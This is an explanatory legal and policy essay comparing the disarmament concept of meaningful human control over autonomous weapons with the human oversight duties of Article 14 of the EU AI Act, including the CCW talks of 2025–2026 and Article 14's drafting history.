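# Meaningful human control over weapons and human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

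## Autonomous weapons and high-risk AI: the background

Meaningful human control is the demand that people know enough about a weapon, have enough influence over it and bear enough responsibility for it when it uses force. Human oversight, in the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), means that people monitor a civilian AI system in use and can disregard, override or stop it. The demand for meaningful human control comes from disarmament campaigning. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, trace the phrase to a 2013 report on British policy by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. By May 2014 it was a major theme when governments met to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. Human oversight is a duty under Article 14 of the AI Act, a product regulation that the EU adopted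 in 2024.

Meaningful human control and human oversight under Article 14 seem similar, but the similarity does not prove that the EU's drafters borrowed from the earlier idea. The two also differ in legal standing. No treaty binds states to meaningful human control, whereas Article 14 is binding law, although the EU has postponed the date from which anyone must comply with it.

### Autonomous weapons and the law of war

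An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. One example is a ship's missile defence. An incoming missile may leave the crew too little time to respond, so sensors detect the missile, a computer identifies it as a threat, and the system fires without anyone pressing a button for that particular target. Officers set the rules under which the system may fire, decide to switch it on, monitor it while it runs and turn it off if circumstances change. A military drone, by contrast, is usually flown remotely by a person who decides on every shot. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with autonomous defences of this kind for ships, vehicles or bases, and noted that the systems had been in service for decades without raising serious doubts about their legality. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots,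 a coalition that wants a ban on autonomous weapons, has focused mostly on future systems.

Whoever attacks, with whatever weapon, must already obey international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Horowitz and Scharre list its main rules:

- Military necessity must justify the use of force.
- Distinction: the attacker must tell combatants from civilians.
- Proportionality: the attacker must weigh the civilian harm to be expected against the military advantage.
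- Precautions: the attacker must take steps to keep civilian casualties low.
- The attacker may not use weapons calculated to cause combatants unnecessary suffering.

A ship's defence system raises few of these questions when it is used against an incoming missile on the open sea, but most of them near a busy air route, where an approaching aircraft may be full of passengers. The officer who leaves the system switched on there must have considered that risk.

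These duties under the law of war fall on the people who use weapons, not on the weapons themselves. Much of the debate about autonomous weapons starts from this point, since a machine that selects its own targets may also make its own mistakes. In 2003, early in the Iraq War, the American Patriot air defence system shot down two aircraft of the coalition it was protecting, killing the pilots. Horowitz and Scharre cite the case to show that it can be hard to identify a person responsible for such an error. They report two views of meaningful human control as a remedy. On the first, it is a principle of design and use that helps armed forces comply with the existing rules. On the second, it is an additional rule, and a weapon that failed it would be illegal even if it perfectly met the requirements of distinction and proportionality.

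### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on both weapons and civilian AI use the metaphor of a loop to describe the human role. A weapon with a human *in* the loop strikes only on a person's command. A weapon with a human *on* the loop selects targets and applies force by itself, while an operator supervises and can override it. A weapon with a human *out* of the loop selects targets and applies force without any human input or interaction. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes definitions of the last two terms in similar wording.

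People use the metaphor of a person "in" or "on" the loop loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define the terms causally, by asking whether the process would produce its output if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If it would, but the person could have prevented or changed the output, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. They illustrate the difference with an older scale that ranks machines by their degree of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. This is only one step among several on the scale, but it changes what happens when the human doesn't respond, since the computer does nothing at level 5 and acts at level 6.

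The answer also depends on which decision is being considered. The officer on the ship is in the loop for switching the missile defence on, because it does nothing until someone activates it, and on the loop for each shot after that. If the shots come faster than anyone can react, the officer is barely on the loop for any single shot and can at best stop later ones.

A gate can give a person no control at all, even though it may seem to give more than a switch. Horowitz and Scharre, drawing on the philosopher Peter Asaro, describe a person in a room with a light bulb and a button, under instructions to press the button every time the bulb lights up. Each press fires a weapon. The person is fully in the loop, because the weapon cannot fire without the press, and under Baum and Laux's definition a mandatory sign-off counts as a gate however routine it has become. But the person knows nothing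 about the target, the surroundings or the consequences, and so never has grounds to refuse, which means that whatever turns on the light determines who is killed. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes 2016), a briefing paper for diplomats, bases the demand for meaningful human control on two premises, one of which is that pressing "fire" because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness, is not human control in any substantive sense.

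The person in the light-bulb example lacks control because they exercise no judgement. Control does not require seeing the target first-hand. A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range also relies entirely on sensors and computers, but Horowitz and Scharre count the pilot as in control because the pilot combines the readings with knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether this attack is lawful. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) argues that even a system off the loop can remain under meaningful human control if it extends its user's will instead of replacing it. This position is contested, but like the light-bulb example, it suggests that a person's position in the loop does not determine whether they control the machine. Baum and Laux make the same distinction for the AI Act. They class the human oversight it requires as a form of being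 on the loop, and add that the law also requires the person to be actually ready and able to intervene.

### How the AI Act works

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most regulators elsewhere had issued ethics guidelines and recommendations; the EU, as Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, points out, chose binding rules. How much those rules demand depends on the risk. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) distinguish four classes:

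| Class | What follows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Prohibition | Inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons |
| High risk | Requirements for the system and duties for those who supply and use it | Software that ranks job applicants |
| Transparency risk | Duties of disclosure | Systems that generate synthetic images or speech |
| Minimal or no risk | No duties, only voluntary codes of conduct | A spam filter |

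An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among them. Annex III also covers credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The second is through Annex I, a list of older EU product safety laws. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. Medical devices are the standard example.

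Two parties carry most of the duties. The provider builds an AI system or has one built, and then markets it or brings it into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, which the Commission takes to mean being responsible for the decision to use it and for how it is used. If a software house sells a supermarket chain a program for ranking job applicants, the software house is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The personnel officer who works with the rankings is neither, because an employee who acts under the organisation's procedures does not become a deployer. The officer is the overseer if the chain assigns human oversight to them. If the chain resells the program under its own trademark or substantially modifies it, the chain takes over the provider's duties. A public authority that builds a system in-house for its own use is both provider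 and deployer.

The high-risk duties are mainly product requirements. Before a system reaches the market, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets a list of requirements, including human oversight. The provider then affixes the CE marking, which toys and kettles also carry, and national market surveillance authorities enforce compliance. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by an outside body, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The software house in the example therefore checks its own program.

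IHL binds the attacker at the moment of attack and concerns a particular target, in a particular place, with particular civilians nearby. The AI Act's high-risk rules mainly bind the provider, before the system is first used, and concern whether it is fit for its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies, including the context and conditions of use. Deployers also have duties, but the main emphasis is on design. Article 14, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, likewise requires the provider to design and develop a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use.

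Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems. It does not cover general-purpose AI models as such, which are the large models behind chatbots and many other products. A separate chapter of the Act covers these models and requires providers of the most advanced ones to notify the European Commission of them and to assess and mitigate their systemic risks. A system built on a general-purpose model comes under Article 14 if its intended purpose is high-risk. If the supermarket chain turned a general chatbot into a tool for sifting applications, it would change the chatbot's intended purpose, and the Act would treat the chain as the provider of a high-risk system.

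### The military exclusion

Article 2(3) excludes weapons from these rules. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act does not apply to AI systems where and in so far as somebody markets, puts into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This applies whatever the type of organisation. The exclusion covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service but not a police force pursuing burglars, because law enforcement is a separate purpose that falls under the Act. The EU's Court of Justice connects national security with activities capable of seriously destabilising a country, such as terrorism, and has held that it does not extend to road safety or the organisation of the courts.

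Recital 24, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the reasons for excluding weapons. The EU treaties leave defence and security largely to the member states, and military conduct is subject to public international law, which the recital calls the "more appropriate legal framework" (quoted from Mishcon de Reya's copy, *Recital 24*). The EU therefore left weapons to international law, where the debate about meaningful human control was already under way.

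The word "exclusively" is hard to apply because much of the technology serves both armies and civilians. A remote biometric identification system, for example, identifies people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. If a company sells it only to armed forces for military use, the Act does not apply. If the police then borrow it to look for suspects, even temporarily, the Act applies, and under the European Commission's guidelines the police must make sure that the system complies before they use it. If the company offers it from the start for both national security and law enforcement, it is a dual-use system, and the company has a provider's duties. If an army buys an ordinary civilian version, the army's use stays outside the Act under the last sentence of the recital, quoted by the data-protection firm DATUREX.

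Critics find this line difficult to maintain. In Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, the expert Lingevičius observes that some European companies develop military AI while also supplying law enforcement, and objects that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. That criticism is fair of the Act's articles, though the recital does address such systems. But a recital only guides the reading of a law, and the Commission describes its own guidelines as non-binding, so the Court of Justice would have the final say on how to interpret the Act.

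The two regimes mostly govern different uses. A missile defence system bought only by navies will never need a CE marking under the AI Act, and the principle of distinction does not apply to a hiring program. Both regimes can apply to the same product over its lifetime, as when the police take over a military camera system, but each use still falls under its own law. Comparing the regimes therefore means comparing their ideas about control, and neither fills gaps in the other.

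### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were to apply in general from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, on 27 July 2026, an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force and postponed them. The official text, the European Union's Regulation 2026/1744, sets two new dates:

| Route into the high-risk class | High-risk duties, Article 14 included, apply from |
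|---|---|
| Annex III (sensitive uses such as hiring, credit or biometrics) | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I (products under EU safety law, and their safety components) | 2 August 2028 |

The lawmakers' stated reason was that the technical standards, guidance and national authorities needed for compliance were late. As of October 2026, nobody has had to comply with Article 14, so there is no enforcement record, and any judgement of it has to rest on its wording and on what people know about overseeing machines in general.

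The Act will apply to high-risk systems put on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a hiring program sold in 2026 and never redesigned could be used for years without meeting Article 14. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design doesn't change.

The Omnibus also changed some of the Act's substance, for instance by softening the general duty to promote AI literacy among staff. Two of its changes concern the reach of Article 14. It moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly, and the Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other Annex I products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing safety law already protects people at least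 as well. There it may limit particular requirements of the Act, including Article 14, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall.

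## What "meaningful human control" requires

One premise of Roff and Moyes's 2016 briefing paper is that people widely regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. Hardly anyone in the weapons debate defends such a machine, but they disagree about what makes control "meaningful". Since 2013, campaigners, scholars, the Red Cross and governments have each proposed criteria. No two of their lists match, but they overlap enough to yield a common set.

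### The first lists of conditions

Article 36 wanted people to control each individual attack. A commander who approves a month of strikes on targets yet to be found would not meet this standard, because that commander controls the campaign but none of the attacks in it. In a November 2013 memorandum to diplomats, the organisation set out three requirements for control over an attack. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and later effects there. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome. Someone who starts an attack by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on meets the second requirement but lacks the information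 needed for the first.

Roff and Moyes added requirements for the technology itself. In their version, it must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and its user must have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context. People must exercise their judgement and act in time, with the possibility of intervening later, and someone must be accountable. The requirements for the technology are needed because an operator can know everything about a target and still not control the attack if nobody can foresee how the weapon will behave.

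Horowitz and Scharre start from the weapons that armed forces already use. They require operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, must also make effective control possible. They do not require that anyone be able to stop the weapon after launch, which would rule out ordinary artillery shells if applied to every weapon.

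### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), tried to explain what such lists are for. They borrowed from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory a person controls an action, in the sense that matters for blame and praise, if the action comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and that is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven carried both ideas over to systems made up of people and machines, and so arrived at two conditions:

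- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in the system's design or use understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

When the ship's missile defence operates near a busy air route, the crew has a decisive reason to hold fire if an approaching object is an airliner. The test for tracking is whether the outcome would have been different if the object had been an airliner instead of a missile. Suppose the computer sorts objects by speed and course alone, and classifies some descending airliners as missiles. It would then fire at those airliners too, and if it fires before the officer can react, the system doesn't track the crew's reason, however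 attentive the officer is.

The problem can be fixed without relying on the officer. Engineers could make the computer check for the identification signal that civil aircraft send, or the navy could forbid the automatic mode within a certain distance of an air route. The "system" in this account includes the machine, the people and the rules, so a standing order can make the system respond to a reason that the software does not account for.

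Now suppose the engineers have added the signal check. They know it fails when an aircraft's transmitter is broken, but they have never told the navy. The officer on watch has not been properly trained and believes the system is infallible. If the system shoots down an airliner with a broken transmitter, nobody had the understanding that tracing requires, because the engineers did not understand the conditions in which the navy would use the system, and the officer, who knew those conditions, did not know about the defect. The system would fail the tracing condition even if it had tracked the crew's reasons on every earlier day.

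This account explains how people who never fire a weapon can still control it, through its design or through standing orders. It is less useful as a test, because it gives no threshold for how reliably a system must respond to reasons and doesn't settle whose reasons count when a commander and the civilians below want different things. A procurement officer could not use it to reject a weapon without first turning it into something like the lists.

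### Different control for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher of science, argue that no single level of control suits every weapon. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they start from the person's three tasks, which are to catch the machine's errors before they cause harm, to make it possible to hold someone accountable, and to ensure that a moral agent makes any decision to kill. How much control these tasks require depends on the mission, the surroundings and the weapon's abilities.

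Amoroso and Tamburrini grade control on a five-level scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the highest level, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, the machine lists targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, the machine chooses a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the machine chooses and a person has a limited time to veto. At the lowest, the machine attacks with no human involvement. The two highest levels are the default, and states would have to agree internationally on any exception. Defences against incoming missiles are a natural candidate for veto-only control because the crew has little time and the targets are objects, but a vehicle that searches a town for fighters is not. The model is more precise than the word "meaningful" because it sets rules for particular cases, but states would have to negotiate each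 rule.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of IHL, focuses less on the operator than on the weapon and where it is used. Since 2021 it has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and those that target human beings. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target and on the duration, area, scale and situations of use, along with effective supervision and the ability to intervene. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) repeats the call for a ban on weapons that target people, because the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not endanger civilians, the wounded and soldiers trying to surrender. It would also confine autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and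 warships. A civilian bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target in the morning but an ordinary bus again by the afternoon, and a weapon launched in between would not detect the change.

On this view, some weapons are unacceptable however closely people supervise them. Horowitz and Scharre's conditions don't rule out any weapon entirely, because an operator who knows enough about the target, the weapon and the context could in principle satisfy them with any weapon.

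### The American formula

The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". Its policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023), instead requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...".

A commander can exercise judgement once, by deciding why, when, where and how to use a weapon, even if nobody can influence the weapon afterwards, whereas control suggests a continuing influence over what happens. The word "appropriate" also leaves the level of judgement for the department itself to decide.

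The directive's requirements are closer to the other accounts than its wording suggests. The Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises the US Congress, notes that the directive defines autonomous weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. The weapon's interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators" so that they can make informed decisions, and the department must test both hardware and software. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, which helps explain why these requirements resemble Horowitz and Scharre's conditions of knowledge, testing and training.

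### Six criteria

The accounts yield six criteria against which one can measure Article 14 of the AI Act:

| Criterion | What it demands | Who asks for it, among others |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Those responsible can anticipate what the weapon will do, and with what effects, where they use it | Roff and Moyes; the ICRC |
| Limits on context | Bounds on targets, area, duration and scale | The ICRC; Amoroso and Tamburrini |
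| Understanding | Those who decide know enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings | Article 36; Horowitz and Scharre; Directive 3000.09 |
| Ability to intervene | Someone can stop or change the attack in time | Roff and Moyes; the ICRC |
| Competent and authorised people | The people in charge have the training and the power to act | Horowitz and Scharre; Directive 3000.09 |
| Responsibility | Particular people answer for the outcome | Article 36; Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |

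The criteria depend on one another. Limits on area and duration make a weapon easier to predict, because fewer things can happen in an hour over open sea than in a week over a city. The power to intervene is of little use to an operator who doesn't understand what the weapon is doing. A regime that drops one of the six criteria may therefore lose more than a sixth of the protection.

The table omits Article 36's criterion of positive action, since whoever performs that action well already meets the conditions of understanding and authority. It also omits the ICRC's ban on targeting people, because that ban is about which weapons should exist and the six criteria cover only how people control them.

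### From guiding principles to a draft

Since 2017, governments have discussed the same matters in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). All of the convention's 128 states parties may take part, and the group decides by consensus, so one objection can block a text.

Its first substantial result was a set of eleven guiding principles, which the states parties endorsed in 2019. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), the states agreed that IHL governs lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use force, and that governments must consider the risk of terrorists acquiring such weapons. The principles use the term "human-machine interaction" where campaigners would use "human control", and they let its quality and extent vary with the circumstances. Responsibility is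 the only one of the six criteria that the principles firmly include.

In 2023 the states parties gave the group a mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. Starting in 2024, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" after each round of talks. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes its wording as a provisional, rough consensus. The version of 18 December 2025, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, opens by stating that no part of it has reached consensus until the whole text has.

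Box III, the central part of that version, bans some uses outright. Nobody may use a weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, or one whose effects in attack people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. For all other autonomous weapons, the box makes "context-appropriate human judgement and control" a condition of complying with international law. States should ensure it by measures that include the following:

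- They operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and pays due regard to ethical considerations.
- They make sure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, for instance by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- They prevent the weapon from significantly changing the parameters of its mission without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
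- They make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- They keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

Boxes IV and V add duties that apply throughout the weapon's life. States should test the weapon, including in realistic simulations, train operators and commanders in its capabilities and limits, and give them understandable interfaces. States should also counter unintended bias in the data and automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

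All six criteria appear in the December text, but some are worded more strongly than others. The bans apply "in all circumstances" or without qualification, and states "must" ensure individual accountability, but most of the measures that would make up control are ones states "should" take. A drone that destroys itself after an hour would satisfy the measure on deactivation, even if nobody could recall it or intervene before then.

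Campaigners wanted more on responsibility than Box V's mention of a chain of "human command and control". In its *Statement on Box V* (March 2026), the coalition Stop Killer Robots said that such chains must always be human and that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

### The report of September 2026

The chair turned the rolling text into a draft report, which the group's secretariat circulated on 7 July 2026, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Paragraph 36 now contained the measures of control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, welcomed four of them: a responsible chain of command, operational restrictions, the rule that only a human can change the targets and the mission, and the ability to deactivate the weapon.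 Paragraph 39 went further than the December text. According to the ICRC, it would have required states to make the functions of identifying, selecting and engaging targets adequately predictable and reliable, and the weapon's operation traceable and explainable. The draft no longer limited the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, a limit the ICRC wanted restored.

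Delegates adopted the final report by consensus, officially on Friday 4 September, after talks that ran into the night. The chair presented it to states the following week and called the result "monumental". The substance of his speech is in the United Nations' automatic transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, though the UN does not treat such transcripts as official records. The result includes a requirement of control and human judgement, details of how people exercise them, and measures on responsibility and accountability. It also requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances.

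Human Rights Watch judged the report "significantly watered down" and named Russia and the United States among the states that had insisted on changes. It said the final version leaves out references to design and development and to ethical considerations, narrows the relevant law from all international law to IHL, and drops the language on predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria's delegate told the meeting that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental" changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch still considered the text good enough to start negotiating from.

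The word order changed from "human judgement and control" in the December text to "control and human judgment" in the final formula. "Human" no longer clearly modifies "control", so a state could argue that a machine may exercise the control. Human Rights Watch had asked the group to attach "human" to both words. Greece preferred the older wording but accepted the new one because, according to its delegate in a United Nations transcript, the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

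The word "meaningful" had disappeared long before. On 1 September 2026, Peacemomo and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, held a side event at the talks whose title included the words "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". According to UNODA, the event compared the EU's AI Act with South Korea's AI law to see how to put human judgement and control into practice. Participants in the weapons debate were thus looking to the AI Act for ideas.

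The definition of the weapons also affects what people have to control. Paragraph 25 of the final report, quoted in the lawyer Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), covers any combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. The chair assured delegates that the new wording meant the same thing, but Sari objects that in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the parts that work together may change from one strike to the next, so nobody can say in advance what belongs to the weapon. If Sari is right, it becomes harder to say which machines an operator has to understand.

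Paragraph 25 also depends on what a system can do. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on what a system was designed to do. The AI Act takes nearly the opposite approach, since a system's intended purpose largely determines whether it counts as high-risk.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE had recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide on further work. The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. According to Anews, a Turkish broadcaster, the conference gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

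The mandate is weaker than most states wanted. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument but failed to win consensus. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the mandate uses the verb "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate".

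News reports of the outcome do not mention whether the conference endorsed the GGE's elements, so their formal standing is uncertain, although any state party could have blocked them in September. Endorsement would not have made them binding. The new group is due to finish in 2028. By then Article 14 should already apply to the sensitive uses in Annex III, so the AI Act will probably have binding rules on human oversight before the weapons talks produce even a recommendation on whether their own rules should be binding.

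### Too vague, or unnecessary?

Critics of human control as a legal standard have objected that it is too vague and that IHL makes it superfluous. The United States raised the second objection in the GGE, arguing that IHL does not itself require human control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a civil-society record of the talks, reports that the United Kingdom conceded this but replied that human control is essential for complying with IHL. People must be able to make informed judgements about the use of a weapon and to control its effects, which requires them to take the context into account.

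The British reply justifies human control as a means of complying with IHL. IHL binds people, and a person cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage without some idea of what the weapon will do. But if a machine distinguished civilians from combatants better without supervision than with it, this argument would no longer support supervising each attack. Only someone who values human decisions about killing for their own sake, as Amoroso and Tamburrini do, could still object to removing supervision. The American point therefore refutes the claim that the law already requires human control. It does not show that a new rule would be useless, because present weapons do not perform better unsupervised.

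Vague terms are common in IHL itself. An attack is disproportionate if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive", and an attacker must take "feasible" precautions. No treaty attaches a number to either word, but military manuals and court judgments have made their meaning more definite over decades. They have done little of this for "human control", which is a reason to spell it out, and the lists from Article 36 onwards show that this is possible. The ICRC made a similar point when it urged states not to lose the detail of paragraph 36.

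The lists still set no thresholds for how predictable a weapon must be or how many seconds an operator needs. According to Reaching Critical Will, Brazil defended the term "context-appropriate" by arguing that the necessary control varies with the system, the environment and the mission. Because it does vary, somebody has to set the level for each weapon. Russia's delegate, according to the United Nations transcript, called human control important for compliance and wanted each state to choose its forms and methods. Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" sets no standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant, direct control, according to another United Nations transcript. Austria warned against this spread of national interpretations. Until states agree on a firmer standard, the government that fields a weapon also decides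 how much control over it is enough.

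## What Article 14 requires and where it came from

Article 14 leaves the first decision about how much oversight is enough to the provider of a high-risk AI system, much as the weapons talks leave such decisions to governments. The provider designs the system, decides what oversight it needs and, for most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, checks its own work, though an authority or a court may later disagree. The provider's freedom depends on a few words, several of which changed between the European Commission's proposal of April 2021 and the law of 2024.

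### The five paragraphs

Paragraph 1 requires systems to be designed for effective oversight, and it expressly includes the interface. If the ranking program that the supermarket chain bought shows the personnel officer only a list of forty names in order, the officer cannot notice that it has marked an applicant down for a year of parental leave. The officer has a chance of noticing if the interface shows each application next to its score.

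Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The text reproduced by Osborne Clarke defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from human behaviour the provider could have expected. If the software house can foresee that store managers will also consult the rankings when deciding on promotions, it has to consider that use too. Oversight matters most for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy.

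In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out that much of the literature justifies human oversight as a protection of human autonomy, whereas Article 14 mentions only the reduction of risk. The difference would matter if a second machine caught a system's errors better than any person could. The provider would still have to make human oversight possible, because paragraph 1 has no exception, but the oversight would no longer serve paragraph 2's aim of reducing risk.

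Paragraph 3 divides oversight measures into two types. The provider builds some into the system "when technically feasible", for instance a warning that an application differs too much from the ones used in testing. The provider identifies others for the deployer to carry out, such as rereading every tenth rejected application. The measures must be commensurate with the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. A provider may use one type or both, so it might be tempted to build very little and put the rest in the instructions for the deployer.

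Paragraph 4 limits that temptation. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it in order to detect and deal with anomalies;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
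- (e) intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state, with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

Paragraph 5 also requires at least two people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it. Police, migration and border authorities may be exempt.

### A duty about design or about performance?

The word "enabled" in paragraph 4 means that the duty concerns what overseers are able to do. If the personnel officer clicks through forty rankings in two minutes because the store allows no more time, the oversight is worthless, but the software house has not necessarily breached Article 14. A separate article requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, so the two companies share responsibility for what happens in practice.

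The word "effectively" rules out a purely formal reading, however. If trained officers with a reasonable amount of time cannot find the program's errors through its interface, people cannot effectively oversee it, whatever controls it has. Article 14 regulates design, much as a car manufacturer must fit brakes that stop the car but isn't responsible if the driver fails to press the pedal. The test of the design is what overseers can achieve with it, which agrees with Baum and Laux's view that a place on the loop is not enough by itself.

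The article doesn't specify how effective oversight has to be. Kowalczewska (2024), in *Human oversight and risk-based approach to artificial intelligence*, reports other scholars' criticisms that the Act gives providers procedures to follow but little substantive guidance on effectiveness, and that it leaves them considerable freedom to determine the circumstances that trigger oversight. Corrêa and colleagues add that the Act has no provisions on how long human oversight should last.

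The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" allows the five abilities to vary between systems. A stop button matters far more on a machine that doses medicine than on a program that ranks job applicants and is idle between vacancies. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) gives a reason why providers should not read the phrase as permission to save money. Discussing similar flexibility in an earlier Commission paper, it argues that the systems concerned are already classified as high-risk, which leaves little room for weak measures. This is persuasive as an argument for a minimum standard, but it cannot settle every case, because the high-risk class runs from hiring software to medical devices, and the phrase would be pointless if all of them needed the same oversight.

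### How the wording changed

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states sit, and the European Parliament then each proposed amendments before they agreed on a common text. The main differences between the proposal and the final Article 14 are these:

| Point | Proposal of April 2021 | Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
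| What does the enabling | Oversight measures "shall enable" the overseers | The provider supplies the system so that the overseers "are enabled" |
| Qualification | "as appropriate to the circumstances" | "as appropriate and proportionate" |
| Understanding | "fully" understand the capacities and limitations | "properly" understand the "relevant" capacities and limitations |
| Anomalies | Overseers can detect and address the signs "as soon as possible" | Overseers can monitor the system, "including in view of detecting and addressing" anomalies |
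| Scale of the measures | No general rule | Commensurate with risks, level of autonomy and context of use |

The first two changes come from the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a compromise text that the French presidency circulated on 13 January 2022. The presidency wanted to clarify that the technical requirements for oversight fall on the provider, and to ensure that they are "not too excessive". It dealt with some comments about the user, now called the deployer, in a different article. Under the 2021 wording, the "measures" that had to enable the overseers included those left to the user. The new sentence is about how the provider supplies the system, so Article 14 became a lighter duty and more clearly one about design.

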